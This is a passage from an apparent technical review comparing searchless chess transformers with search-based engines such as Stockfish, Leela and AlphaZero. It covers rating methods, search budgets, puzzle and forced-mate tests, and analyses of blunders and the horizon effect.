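The available engines are stronger than the transformer, so the obvious way to match their strength is to weaken an engine. There are several ways to do this, and they produce different kinds of mistakes even at the same rating.

A depth limit stops the search after a set number of plies. A mate in five takes nine plies, so a plain minimax search finds it exactly when the limit is nine or more. The effect on Stockfish is harder to predict because it skips many moves. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply at high depths. As a result, it misses some short mates until it searches much deeper than plain minimax would need to.

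People often find games against depth-limited engines lopsided. One player complained in the forum thread *OT* that such engines outplayed him for much of the game and then lost through one or two blunders. This is only an anecdote, but it closely resembles the usual description of searchless players. A sudden blunder after a long stretch of good play is therefore not enough to show that a program lacks search.

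A node limit instead caps the number of positions searched, so the depth can vary with the position. The formula given earlier for perfectly ordered alpha-beta gives about 2,000 positions at the bottom of the tree for a four-ply search when every position has 30 legal moves, or for a six-ply search when every position has ten. Unlike an engine with a depth limit, one with a node limit therefore searches deeper in simple endgames. Two versions of the same engine, weakened to the same rating in these two ways, could differ in how reliably they finish won games.

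Node limits raise a different problem for Leela and AlphaZero. With a limit of one node, Leela plays the move its policy network ranks highest, without searching. The T82 network already has a rating of 2292 in this mode, so bringing Leela with T82 down to the transformer's 2299 would mean removing almost all of its search. The comparison would then be between two players that barely search or don't search at all. AlphaZero is a better candidate because its network is much weaker on its own. It should reach 2299 at some limit below 400 simulations while still doing a substantial search.

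A time limit is the easiest limit to set on an engine's search, but it is the hardest to reproduce because a faster computer searches more positions in the same time. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish on different hardware for the tournament and the Lichess games, so 50 milliseconds may not have allowed the same amount of search in both.

How an engine divides its time also affects its strength. The two versions of Stockfish in the tournament used about the same total time per position, but the one that spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move was rated 224 points below the one that could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves. The first version had to spend as long on hopeless moves as on promising ones.

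The fourth method, used by Stockfish's skill levels, leaves the search unchanged and adds random errors to the choice of move. A post in the Lichess forum thread *How strong are the stockfish levels?* describes the site's version. At every level below full strength, the engine searches for the four best moves, adds a random amount to each score, and plays the move with the highest total. The random amounts are larger at lower skill levels, and Lichess also limits the search depth.

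| Lichess level | Skill setting | Depth limit | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 1500 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 1900 |
| 7 | 15 | 13 | 2300 |
| 8 | Full strength | 22 | 2800 or more |

The estimates are the forum poster's own. They are meant to approximate over-the-board classical ratings, and the poster warned against comparing them with any rating on Lichess. They therefore don't establish that level 7 is an even match for a transformer rated 2299, though they seem to make it a natural opponent.

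Noise creates mistakes that even a shallow search would avoid. In a game described in the forum thread *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, the engine could have checkmated a beginner with one rook move, but it moved the rook to a different square and eventually lost. Level 2 searches up to five plies, and finding a mate in one takes only one ply, so the depth limit cannot explain the mistake.

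Stockfish's skill levels are a poor choice for studying blunders because the engine finds simple tactics and then discards some of them at random. A researcher who matched the transformer with a Stockfish weakened this way might see the engine miss more simple tactics and wrongly conclude that a trained network handles them better than search does.

Stockfish also has a UCI_Elo setting that lets the user request a rating. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* gives the range as 1320 to 3190. A developer's note reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) explains that Stockfish converts the requested rating into a skill level. A Stockfish set to 2000 is therefore also a strong engine with random errors added. The developer calls the link to an outside rating list "a bit weak".

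### New ratings from a weakened Stockfish

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, used this setting to rate a large group of chess programs on one scale. CHSM8 is a transformer that learned from human games and can follow written instructions about playing style. Badanin also tested other public models, including the three from Ruoss and colleagues. Most of them played 1,000 games against Stockfish 17.1, set to 2000 and given 0.05 seconds per move. He converted each model's average score *S* into a rating with

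$$2000 + 400\log_{10}\frac{S}{1-S}$$

This is the Elo formula turned round, so a score of 50% gives a rating of 2000.

Badanin also calculated a second set of ratings from 64,746 games, including matches between his own models and the others. These use a Bradley–Terry model, which applies the Elo formula to all the games at once and adjusts the ratings until, for every player *i* except the one with a fixed rating,

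$$\sum_j S_{ij} = \sum_j N_{ij}E_{ij}$$

where *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of points that *i* scored against *j*, *N*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of games they played, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the score per game that their ratings predict. In other words, each player's total score has to equal the total that the ratings predict. Badanin fixed Stockfish at 2000.

| Transformer | Tournament of Ruoss and colleagues | Badanin, against Stockfish only | Badanin, all games |
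|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2403 | 2321 |
| 136 million | 2259 | 2584 | 2431 |
| 270 million | 2299 | 2505 | 2418 |

The ratings in Badanin's columns are higher, but the scales have different starting points, so the higher ratings do not mean that the networks play better than Ruoss and colleagues reported. The gaps between the networks should depend less on the starting point, but they also changed. The largest network led the smallest by 274 points in the original tournament and by only about 100 in each of Badanin's columns.

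The order of the two larger networks also changed, with the middle network 79 rating points ahead of the largest against Stockfish. That lead reflects scores of about 97% and 95%. Over all the games, the difference between the two networks' ratings is within the margin of error.

### A near match with ChessLFM

Badanin also tested a searchless player and a search engine that are close in strength. The engine is ChessLFM, a small language model that Maxime Labonne trained to imitate Stockfish. It can search to depth three, and with this search it was rated 2001 against Stockfish. It then played 1,000 games against each of three searchless CHSM8 models.

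| Searchless player | Rating against Stockfish | Predicted score against ChessLFM with search | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSM8 after its main training | 1837 | 28% | 47.7% |
| Version trained further on stronger players' games | 1890 | 35% | 57.5% |
| Version trained further on Magnus Carlsen's games | 1903 | 36% | 59.7% |

The predicted scores come from applying the Elo formula to the ratings against Stockfish. All three models did far better than predicted, and two of them beat an opponent that was supposed to be about 100 points stronger. The first model was roughly even with ChessLFM, since 47.7% is within sampling error of 50%. Badanin's ratings from all the games also put the two close together, at 1953 and 1969.

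ChessLFM and the CHSM8 model are evenly matched in direct play, but ChessLFM scored about 50% against the weakened Stockfish, while the CHSM8 model scored about 28%. Badanin points out that results against this Stockfish measure how well a model copes with one engine that mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes. ChessLFM's short search may help it exploit those mistakes. But search cannot be the whole explanation, because the searchless transformers of Ruoss and colleagues also had higher ratings against Stockfish than over all the games.

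This near match provides little evidence about how the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues differ from a search engine of equal strength. CHSM8 is much weaker than those transformers, and it learned to imitate human moves, so many of its mistakes may be typical human ones. ChessLFM is also a different network, so any difference in mistakes could come from its training instead of its search.

### One pool and one time control

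Two players that are evenly matched under one set of test conditions may not be under another. The Stockfish FAQ lists the time control, the opponents and the choice of opening positions among the factors that affect an Elo difference. Openings matter partly because they affect how many games are drawn. If one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79, it scores 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo points. Starting from positions that favour one side produces fewer draws and can make the same two engines look further apart. A set of openings that leads to many draws could make two unequal players look evenly matched.

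Matching two players closely in strength takes many games, because ratings based on few games are uncertain. Badanin estimates that his ratings could be off by about 70 points either way after 100 games, and 21 points after 2,000. Ruoss and colleagues' network played 174 games against people, which would be too few to match it closely with another player in that pool.

Time control affects matched players differently, because only the search engine can use extra time. If the two are equally strong at one second per move, the engine will probably be stronger at ten seconds and weaker at a tenth of a second. In games with a clock, the balance can shift between moves, because the engine may spend much longer on one position than on another.

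A fixed node budget avoids much of this problem and lets other researchers repeat the match on different hardware. Running the engine at a few budgets just above and below the one that gives an even score would also help. If the searchless player still makes more mistakes of a certain kind than both the slightly weaker and slightly stronger versions, a small error in the matching probably isn't the cause.

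## The same network with and without search

Researchers can separate the effect of search from that of the network by keeping the network the same and changing only how the program uses it. These experiments show how much of an engine's strength comes from search. They reveal little about how players of similar strength differ in their mistakes, because the resulting players are not equally strong.

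### One network, three players

Ruoss and colleagues tested two networks with and without search, Leela's T82 and an AlphaZero network from 2020. Both are convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer. Each network entered the tournament as three players. The first used policy play, the second used one-ply lookup with the value output, and the third used MCTS with 400 simulations per move.

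| Version | Network evaluations per move | T82 rating | T82 time per move | AlphaZero rating | AlphaZero time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy play | 1 | 2292 | 4.3 ms | 1777 | 4.5 ms |
| One-ply lookup | About 30 | 2418 | 116.8 ms | 1992 | 127.1 ms |
| MCTS | Up to about 400 | 2858 | 116.1 ms | 2470 | 293.1 ms |

Search raised T82's rating by 566 points over policy play, and AlphaZero's by 693. By the Elo formula, either engine would score at least 96% against its own policy network without search. One-ply lookup achieved only 22% of the rating gain for T82 and 31% for AlphaZero. Most of the gain therefore came from examining the opponent's replies and the moves that follow them, which one-ply lookup does not do.

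The size of the gain depends on the opponents. Search raised T82's rating by 396 points against bots on Lichess, compared with 566 against other opponents, although each version played fewer than 50 games against the bots.

A better network can replace a lot of search. T82 with one-ply lookup finished 52 points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations, which implies an expected score of 43%. The two were closer in strength than the DeepMind transformer was to any search engine in the tournament, but this comparison is also between two different networks.

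These gains may overstate what search would add to other searchless players. Developers trained both networks to guide a search, so policy play uses them in a way they were not designed for. DeepMind trained its transformers to play without search, and the tournament included no version of them with search.

Lookup's advantage over policy play was much smaller for CF-240M, the Leela-type transformer. Monroe and Chalmers played 1,000 games with each version against the largest DeepMind transformer. Policy play was rated 2347 and lookup 2385, each with a margin of error of 10. Lookup used roughly twenty times as much computation and scored about five more points per hundred games. It added most to AlphaZero, the weakest of the three policies, and least to CF-240M, the strongest, so it may add less as a network's policy improves. But three networks with different training and opponents are too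 few to establish a trend.

### Strength at five search budgets

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured the effect of search over a much wider range. He trained a small AlphaZero-style network, with 6.32 million parameters, for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics cards. He then ran the network without search and with four search budgets against Stockfish 13. Each match had 100 games, with each side playing 50 openings once as White and once as Black.

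| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy play) | 1658 | | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 | 41 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of doublings, counting policy play as one evaluation. The first thousand simulations added 1,267 of the 1,593 points gained, and the last tenfold increase added 137.

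Braun's ratings rest on a published calibration of Stockfish 13 at fixed node limits, so they belong to a different rating pool from those of Ruoss and colleagues. The gains between budgets are also imprecise. Braun played two matches at each budget, against Stockfish at different node limits, and used the rating from the match with the score closer to 50%. At 1,000 simulations, that rating was 2925, while the other match gave 2823. The ratings from the unused matches rise by 611, 495, 245 and 179 points from one budget to the next, so the gains shrink with either set of ratings.

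Search still changed many of the network's moves at budgets where playing strength had begun to level off. In a separate test of a fixed network, the move chosen after 600 simulations matched the move chosen after 10,000 in only 72% of positions. Many of these changes may have been between moves of nearly equal value, which would explain why they added so little strength.

### A shallow search on a language model

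ChessLFM, the small language model that imitates Stockfish, also gains a lot from search. In Badanin's tests against the weakened Stockfish, its rating rose from 1687 without search to 2001 with its own depth-three search. The time per move rose about 30-fold, from 24 to 759 milliseconds. Search also raised its score against the main CHSM8 model from 8.5% to 52.3%. Its score gains from search against the three CHSM8 models convert to between 376 and 429 Elo points.

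ChessLFM's rating against Stockfish poorly predicts its results against CHSM8, even when ChessLFM plays without search. Its rating without search predicts a score of 30% against the main CHSM8 model, but it scored 8.5%. The cause is therefore more likely to be something about the network or its training than the search.

Adding search to a fixed network does not always isolate the effect of search. Badanin also tested Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves, and Matilda, which uses Stockfish to re-rank Maia-3's candidate moves. Maia-3 alone was rated 2271 and Matilda about 3009. Much of this gain could come from Stockfish's own, stronger evaluation of positions.

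### Evaluations in sequence and in parallel

Braun's experiments on parallel search show how much it matters that each MCTS simulation can build on the results of earlier ones.

A graphics card works most efficiently when it evaluates many positions in one batch. To fill a batch from a single search tree, a program can start several simulations before any of their results come back. It temporarily marks the paths already in use so that the simulations spread out, but it still chooses each path without the results of the simulations in progress.

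With the same network and 100 simulations per move, running 16 simulations at a time instead of one lowered the estimated rating by about 235 points. With 1,000 simulations per move, the loss was 45 points, which is within the margin of error, and the match finished about eleven times faster. A larger search has more chances to return to a promising line that the first simulations missed.

The loss at 100 simulations supports the idea that search gets much of its strength from steps that build on one another. One-ply lookup evaluates each move independently, so its evaluations don't build on one another.

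Parallel search also complicates Braun's strength curve, because he ran four simulations at a time in the 10,000-simulation matches and 16 at a time in the 100,000-simulation matches. This may account for some of the flattening, but probably not much, since the loss was already small at 1,000 simulations.

### What a move costs

The times Ruoss and colleagues report are averages over 1,000 opening positions, measured on one of Google's AI chips. T82 took as long to look up about 30 moves as to run 400 simulations.

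The lookup took about as long as a 400-simulation search because the program evaluated the legal moves one after another, at about 4 milliseconds each, roughly the time a single policy evaluation takes. The search averaged 0.3 milliseconds per simulation, presumably because Leela evaluated positions in batches. A lookup program that evaluated all the legal moves in one batch should finish much sooner.

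Ruoss and colleagues describe their searchless programs as orders of magnitude faster than the programs that search. This is fair for T82's policy play, which was 27 times faster than the same network with search, but not for their own largest transformer, which was only about twice as fast as Leela with search.

Counting arithmetic operations avoids some of these problems. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that CF-240M uses 12.8 billion operations for a policy move, against 427 billion for a move by the largest DeepMind transformer. They call this 30 times less computation for slightly better play. Most of the difference arises because policy play needs only one evaluation per move, while lookup needs one for every legal move. They assume 20 legal moves per position, so a single pass through the DeepMind network takes about 21 billion operations, or 1.7 times as many as CF-240M. With the 30 legal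 moves that Ruoss and colleagues assume, the DeepMind transformer would need about 50 times as many operations per move as CF-240M.

Doing less arithmetic also doesn't always make a network faster. Braun found that a network with 112 channels per layer evaluated fewer positions per second than one with 128, even though it did less arithmetic. He estimated that 100,000 simulations with his network would take under five seconds on a single graphics card, but he extrapolated this from other runs.

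### Trading training for search

If training and search both improve play, then some amount of extra training should replace some amount of search at the same strength.

Andy Jones measured how much extra training can replace search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style players of the board game Hex and compared players of equal strength. A player trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much during play. The trade-off ends at a single evaluation per move, because there is no search left to remove.

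The evidence for chess is more piecemeal. Near the end of Braun's project, a further 9.2 hours of training raised the network's average rating by about 3 points. In a separate test between 200 and 1,600 simulations, each doubling of the search added about 81 points. At that stage, search was clearly the better use of computation for this network. These figures don't show how training and search compare in general, because the small network may have had little left to learn from that training method. Braun suggests trying a much larger network or deeper searches during training.

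His experiments with smaller networks allow a rough comparison between network size and search. He trained "student" networks on the search results and game outcomes from the training of larger "teacher" networks. One student, 13 times smaller than its teacher, was 291 points weaker when both ran 64 simulations per move. It matched its teacher only when it ran 850 simulations to the teacher's 64, or about 13 times as many. At that point the two were doing about the same amount of arithmetic.

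The student could not run that many simulations in the same time, because traversing the tree and preparing positions also take time. It ran about three times as many as its teacher and was still 166 points weaker.

Trading network size for search looks worse at larger search budgets. Braun's final student has about 470,000 parameters, again about 13 times fewer than the main network. It reached a rating of 2697 with 10,000 simulations and 2873 with 100,000, while the main network reached 2925 with 1,000. The student needed roughly a hundred times as many simulations to come close to the larger network. This factor is approximate because the ratings have margins of error of 50 to 60 points and the student played only one opponent.

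Braun's results suggest that the quality of the network still matters when the search is deep. One early student was 176 points behind its teacher when both ran 25 simulations and 258 points behind when both ran 250. The final student was 417 points behind at 10,000 simulations and 378 behind at 100,000, which is no clear change. A better network improves every simulation, so its advantage can persist or grow as the search gets larger.

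### How much search the network absorbed

Self-play training can also show how much of a search's strength a network learns to reproduce without searching. Braun estimates that his training run used about 100 billion simulations. The budget for each position rose from 300 to 600 simulations, and the network learned to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves. If it had learned this perfectly, it would play roughly as well without search as a search with that budget per position.

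The network was much weaker without search. The final version scored 1658 playing from its policy alone, while three versions from late in training scored around 2700 with 400 search simulations, about 1,000 points higher.

The largest DeepMind transformer came much closer in strength to its teacher, the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. Its tournament rating was 2299, 412 points below that version's. The two gaps are on different scales, but the difference between them is large and has two plausible causes. The transformer has about 40 times as many parameters as the self-play network, and its teacher doesn't change. In self-play, the teacher is the network's own search, which gets stronger whenever the network does, so the policy is always behind.

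### Designs between search and no search

Some programs are hard to classify as searchless players or search engines. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes SOLIS, a transformer that maps each position to a point in a space with many dimensions. SOLIS learned from five million ChessBench positions to place positions with similar winning chances close together. It scores a position by how far its point lies in the direction from the average point for positions that Black wins to the average point for those that White wins.

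SOLIS searches explicitly, although the title suggests that planning happens inside this learned space. It makes each legal move, scores the resulting positions, keeps the best few, and repeats this up to five plies deep. Minimax then selects the move. The evaluation method is new, with the distance along the arrow serving as the output of a value network.

With this five-ply search, SOLIS reached a rating above 2500 against Stockfish set to various Elo limits. Hamara and colleagues also played it against Stockfish at the same nominal depth, and the larger of their two networks won 107.5 to 92.5 at five plies. They report that SOLIS searched far fewer nodes, but at this depth its maximum was 364, while Stockfish averaged 338. The SOLIS count also includes only the moves it kept. SOLIS has to score every legal move in a position to find the best three, which takes about 3,600 network evaluations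 for a five-ply search with 30 legal moves per position.

They also tested a second scoring formula, which measures from the average Black win instead of from the centre of the space. They credit it with a gain of 10 to 30 Elo for the larger network. But as written, the second formula subtracts the same constant from every score, which cannot change the move that minimax selects. The gain may be due to chance, or the program may differ from the formula.

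Diffusion models are closer to the boundary between playing with and without search. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), Ye and colleagues trained a network to produce its next move along with a short sequence of future moves and positions. The network starts with the whole sequence hidden and fills it in over several passes, so the predicted future can influence its next move. Unlike a searchless player, it generates future positions during play, but it doesn't build a search tree or score alternative lines separately.

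Language models can also write out a search as text. According to Badanin, a model called MAV, by Schultz and colleagues, reaches grandmaster level in two ways. In one, an ordinary MCTS program calls the model to guide its search. In the other, the model writes out the search itself before it gives a move. The second way uses no outside search program, but it is still explicit search if the model chooses its move from the positions it writes out and evaluates. A longer written search takes more time because each additional piece of text requires another pass through the network.

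Writing out reasoning before a move does not guarantee strong play. Badanin tested QUEEN, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters that reasons in words before it moves. It took about 35 seconds per move and earned a rating of 2354 against the weakened Stockfish, with a margin of error of about 50 points because it played only 200 games. The smallest DeepMind transformer took 8 milliseconds per move and earned 2403. The two networks were trained entirely differently, so measuring how much the written reasoning helped QUEEN would require testing QUEEN with and without it.

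## Puzzles and game records: which mistakes each kind of player makes

A rating combines all of a player's mistakes into one number. To find out which mistakes chess programs make, researchers have tested them on puzzles and asked strong players to review the programs' games.

### What a puzzle score separates

Ruoss and colleagues gave 10,000 Lichess puzzles to every player in their tournament. Each puzzle is a position with a known solution, often several moves long, and a player gets credit only for finding every move. Lichess rates puzzles by how often people solve them, and the ratings in this set run from 399 to 2867.

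| Player | Search during play | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy play | None | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, one-ply lookup | None | 82.0% | 1992 |
| T82, policy play | None | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Transformer, 136 million | None | 94.5% | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million | None | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | MCTS | 95.6% | 2470 |
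| T82, one-ply lookup | None | 95.9% | 2418 |
| T82, 400 simulations | MCTS | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Alpha-beta | 99.8% | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Alpha-beta | 100.0% | 2935 |

The puzzle scores of the largest transformer and AlphaZero with search differ by only 0.2 points, well within sampling error, but AlphaZero's rating is 171 points higher. T82 in policy play has almost the same rating as the largest transformer but failed about two and a half times as many puzzles. It solved about as many puzzles as the smallest transformer, whose rating is 267 points lower.

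A given network fails far fewer puzzles with search. T82 failed about 1,140 with policy play, 410 with one-ply lookup and 40 with search. Lookup therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that search did, and the same is true of AlphaZero. But for both networks, lookup gave less than a third of the rating gain that search did.

The reason is probably that a puzzle position already contains a winning move. Once that move is on the board, a good value network can often score the resulting position as winning, so scoring each legal move once may be enough. Most game positions contain no such move, and the player also has to avoid giving one to the opponent. To do that without search, the value network's score has to reflect the danger of a reply that the opponent has not yet played.

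CF-240M, the Leela-type transformer, fits this pattern. Monroe and Chalmers report that it solved 93.5% of the same puzzles by policy play and 97.6% by lookup. Lookup therefore cut its failures by almost two-thirds but raised its rating by only 38 points. Monroe and Chalmers list the largest DeepMind transformer at 93.5%, two points below the score in the table, apparently because they used an earlier version of the results. Small differences between papers on this puzzle set therefore deserve little weight.

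### Forced mates of one to five moves

Puzzle ratings measure how hard a position is for people, which may have little to do with how far ahead a program must look. Forced checkmates are a better test of look-ahead because their length is known. In a mate in *N*, the side to move can give checkmate by its *N*th move, whatever the opponent does.

Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on forced-mate positions with policy play. They used 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four moves, from the collection in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), and 4,465 for mates in five. They counted a position as solved if every move BT4 chose kept the forced mate, so when several moves worked, BT4 could play any of them.

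The table lists its scores alongside the work needed by a full-width search, which examines every legal move down to a fixed depth. Such a search needs 2*N* − 1 plies to find a mate in *N*. The last two columns assume 30 legal moves in every position.

| Mate in | Solved by BT4 | Plies | Final positions, minimax | Final positions, alpha-beta with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 | 30 | 30 |
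| 2 | 98.8% | 3 | 27,000 | 929 |
| 3 | 92.6% | 5 | 24.3 million | 27,899 |
| 4 | 77.2% | 7 | 21.9 billion | 836,999 |
| 5 | 58.0% | 9 | 19.7 trillion | 25.1 million |

Longer mates give BT4 more chances to go wrong, but this explains only part of the fall. A correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four. If that new position is about as hard as the other mates in four, BT4's success rate on the first move is its score on mates in five divided by its score on mates in four (58.0/77.2), or about 75%. The same calculation gives 83% for the first move of a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two. The first move therefore gets harder for BT4 to find as the mate gets further away.

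A full-width search limited to five plies would solve every mate in one, two or three. Its score would drop suddenly on longer mates, where it would have to rely on its evaluation of unfinished lines. BT4 is not certain to find mates of any length. It missed about 12 of the 20,000 mates in one, all of which a one-ply search would find. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. BT4 gives that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives another move, a pawn capture.

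Real alpha-beta engines don't follow the full-width pattern exactly. Their shortcuts can make them miss short mates, as described earlier, but they may also search forcing lines, such as a series of checks, more deeply and find some mates far beyond the nominal depth. The success rate of a real engine with a small search budget would therefore probably decline over several mate lengths too.

So a gradual decline is not enough to identify a searchless player. Comparing its decline with that of an equally strong engine would be useful, but Miłosz and colleagues tested only searchless networks on these mates.

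The decline also does not show how far ahead a 15-layer network could look. After about 2,000 steps of training on its own searchless games, one version of BT4 solved 81.4% of the mates in four, up from 77.2%. Its number of layers had not changed, so at least some of its earlier failures came from what it had learned.

### Near misses

When BT4 fails a puzzle, it usually still ranks the right move near the top. Miłosz and colleagues ran it on another 100,000 puzzles, which contain 231,739 positions where the solver has to move. BT4 chose a wrong move in 6,840 of them, or about 3%. In 71% of these failures, its policy output ranked the right move second. It ranked the right move sixth or lower in only 186 failures.

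These near misses help explain why a modest search improves play so much. MCTS starts with the moves that the network rates highly, so in most of these positions it would soon examine the winning move. It would then need enough simulations to show that the move works.

When a network's policy output misses the best move, its value output sometimes identifies it. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in three moves. BT4's policy ranked the sacrifice third, but its value output gave the resulting position a score of 100%, against at most 62% for the other candidates, so a one-ply lookup would have found it. The puzzle is rated only 1326, so many ordinary players solve it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied a smaller Leela network and found that its last layers sometimes demote a winning move that earlier layers had favoured.

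In another puzzle, rated 2178, neither of BT4's outputs helps it find the winning move, a knight sacrifice. The value output gave BT4 an expected score of 3% after the sacrifice and 6% or 7% after the alternatives. Stockfish searched for 1.5 seconds and scored the sacrifice at 100% and the alternatives at 0%. A player that relies on BT4's immediate judgment would need luck to find this move, whereas one that searches can reject that judgment by following the line.

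### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 on puzzle solutions for 2,000 steps, leaving out all the test puzzles. Its accuracy on the 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.85% to 96.80%. On a harder set of puzzles rated at least 2400, it rose from 60% to 68%.

Its playing strength fell by 258 Elo. In 1,000 games against the original BT4, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

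The researchers blame the difference between puzzle positions and those that arise in the network's own games. A puzzle always has a decisive solution, so a network trained only on puzzles may start to play for one where none exists. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers do not report which moves lost the games. An overly aggressive player would draw few games, as this network did, but so would a player that had become worse at everything.

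In a second experiment, the researchers heavily rewarded one version of BT4 during self-play for spreading its probability over all legal moves. The resulting player was even more lopsided. It still solved 83% of the original 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the unmodified network, so a high puzzle score does not rule out very poor play over a whole game.

### The style of the largest transformer

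Ruoss and colleagues recruited players of National Master strength and above to study their transformer's games on Lichess, and these players' comments are the main evidence about full games. The masters say the transformer plays aggressively and often gives up material for a lasting advantage. They say it guards its own king carefully and sacrifices pawns and pieces to expose the opponent's. One of them found it more enjoyable to play against than a normal engine.

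Some of the transformer's sacrifices are correct. In one game against a human, it gave up two pawns so that White's bishop could not stop one of its remaining pawns from promoting, and Stockfish's analysis supported its moves. Others work only because the opponent makes a mistake. In another game, it gave up a knight to draw out the enemy king. Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound, but the opponent blundered six moves later.

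The masters also call the transformer optimistic because it chooses moves that set difficult problems even when they are not objectively best. Part of this optimism may come from how a lookup player selects moves. Suppose ten moves each offer a 50% chance of winning, and the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 54.6%. By always playing the move with the highest estimate, the program favours moves it overrates. A search engine has the same problem at first, but it then examines the replies to its highest-rated move.

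One game shows how a little search might have helped. Playing Black, the transformer captured a knight with its rook and rated its position as better. Stockfish preferred a different move and rated White as better, and the masters agreed with Stockfish. White took the rook, and Black captured a second knight with one of its own. White's queen then gave check while attacking that black knight, and won it. Black had lost a rook and a knight for two knights.

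By its next turn, two plies after the mistake, the transformer's evaluation had changed to agree with Stockfish's. A two-ply search with the same network could have used that later evaluation before making the capture. The opponent was human, and the transformer still won.

### One blunder, move by move

The transformer's losses to bots follow a simpler pattern. According to the masters, one tactical blunder explains most of them. Ruoss and colleagues publish the full record of one such game, in which the transformer had Black. This was the position before its 21st move, with White's pieces in capitals (N is a knight):

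```
8  .  .  b  .  r  r  k  .
7  p  .  p  .  n  q  p  p
6  .  .  .  b  .  p  .  .
5  .  .  .  p  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  P  .  .  .  .
3  .  P  B  N  .  Q  P  P
2  P  .  .  N  .  P  .  .
1  R  .  .  .  R  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Material is exactly level. The game continued as follows:

1. Black's bishop on c8 took the pawn on h3 (21...Bxh3). Nothing protected that pawn, because White's own pawn on g3 stood between it and the queen.
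2. White pushed the g3 pawn to g4 (22.g4). This opened the row between the queen and the bishop, so the queen now attacked the bishop. The bishop had no safe square. It could take the pawn on g4, but the queen would recapture, and White's pieces guarded both g2 and f1.
3. Black attacked the g4 pawn with 22...f5, and White took the bishop (23.Qxh3).
4. Black took the pawn on g4 and the queen took back (23...fxg4 24.Qxg4). White had won a bishop and a pawn for two pawns.

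The game lasted until White gave checkmate on move 61, but Black never recovered the piece.

The refutation takes four plies: Black's capture, White's pawn push, any black move, and the queen's capture of the bishop. Black can get at most two pawns for the bishop, so a full-width search to that depth would reject 21...Bxh3 even if it evaluated positions only by counting pieces. Stockfish would almost certainly have found the refutation within 50 milliseconds too, so the network's mistake is unlikely to come from bad training labels.

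The pawn on h3 is undefended before White's key reply, 22.g4, which neither captures anything nor gives check. To reject the capture on h3, the network has to account for a line that opens only after that reply.

The masters' finding is limited evidence about searchless play because Ruoss and colleagues don't report how many losses the masters examined, and nobody reviewed a search engine's losses in the same way. Strong players often lose through a single decisive mistake, and people say the same of depth-limited engines. The move 21...Bxh3 stands out because its refutation is so short for a mistake by a player of this strength.

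### How small blunder rates add up

A player of either kind can choose well on nearly every move and still lose many games to blunders. If it blunders on a fraction *b* of its moves, independently each time, its chance of at least one blunder in *n* moves is

$$1-(1-b)^n$$

If blunders were independent, a player who blundered on 1% of moves would have a 33% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves and a 55% chance in 80. Halving the rate to 0.5% would reduce the 40-move figure to 18%. But blunders cluster in complicated positions, so at the same average rate, more games tend to have no blunders while others have several.

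A blunder also does no harm if the opponent misses the refutation. This may help explain why the transformer's rating is 596 points lower against bots than against people. Suppose it blundered on 1% of its moves, games lasted 40 moves, bots punished every blunder and people punished one in five. Blunders would then lose it 33% of its games against bots but only 8% against people. If it won all the others, the Elo formula would put it 122 points above the bots and 432 above the people, a difference of 310 points. These rates are invented, but they show that a large part of the gap could arise even if the transformer played the same way against both.

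### The horizon effect

Alpha-beta engines have their own characteristic mistake, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. The engine delays a loss beyond the depth of its search and then treats the loss as avoided.

Suppose an engine that searches four plies is about to lose a bishop to a pawn push like the one that trapped the bishop on h3. After any quiet move, the opponent can trap the bishop at ply two and take it at ply four, so the search scores the move at −3. But the engine can also sacrifice a pawn that the opponent must take. This delays the capture of the bishop to ply six, beyond the search's limit, so the search scores the sacrifice at −1 and the engine plays it. On its next turn the bishop is still in danger, and the engine may give up another pawn.

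Quiescence search, which follows captures to their end, solves only part of this problem. In the example, the main search stops just after the quiet move that traps the bishop, with the engine to move. Quiescence search normally lets the side to move decline to capture and accept the current evaluation, so it may miss the loss of the bishop. A deeper search would find this loss but could still miss those beyond its new limit. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) lists this limited depth as a weakness of minimax, because the number of positions grows exponentially with depth.

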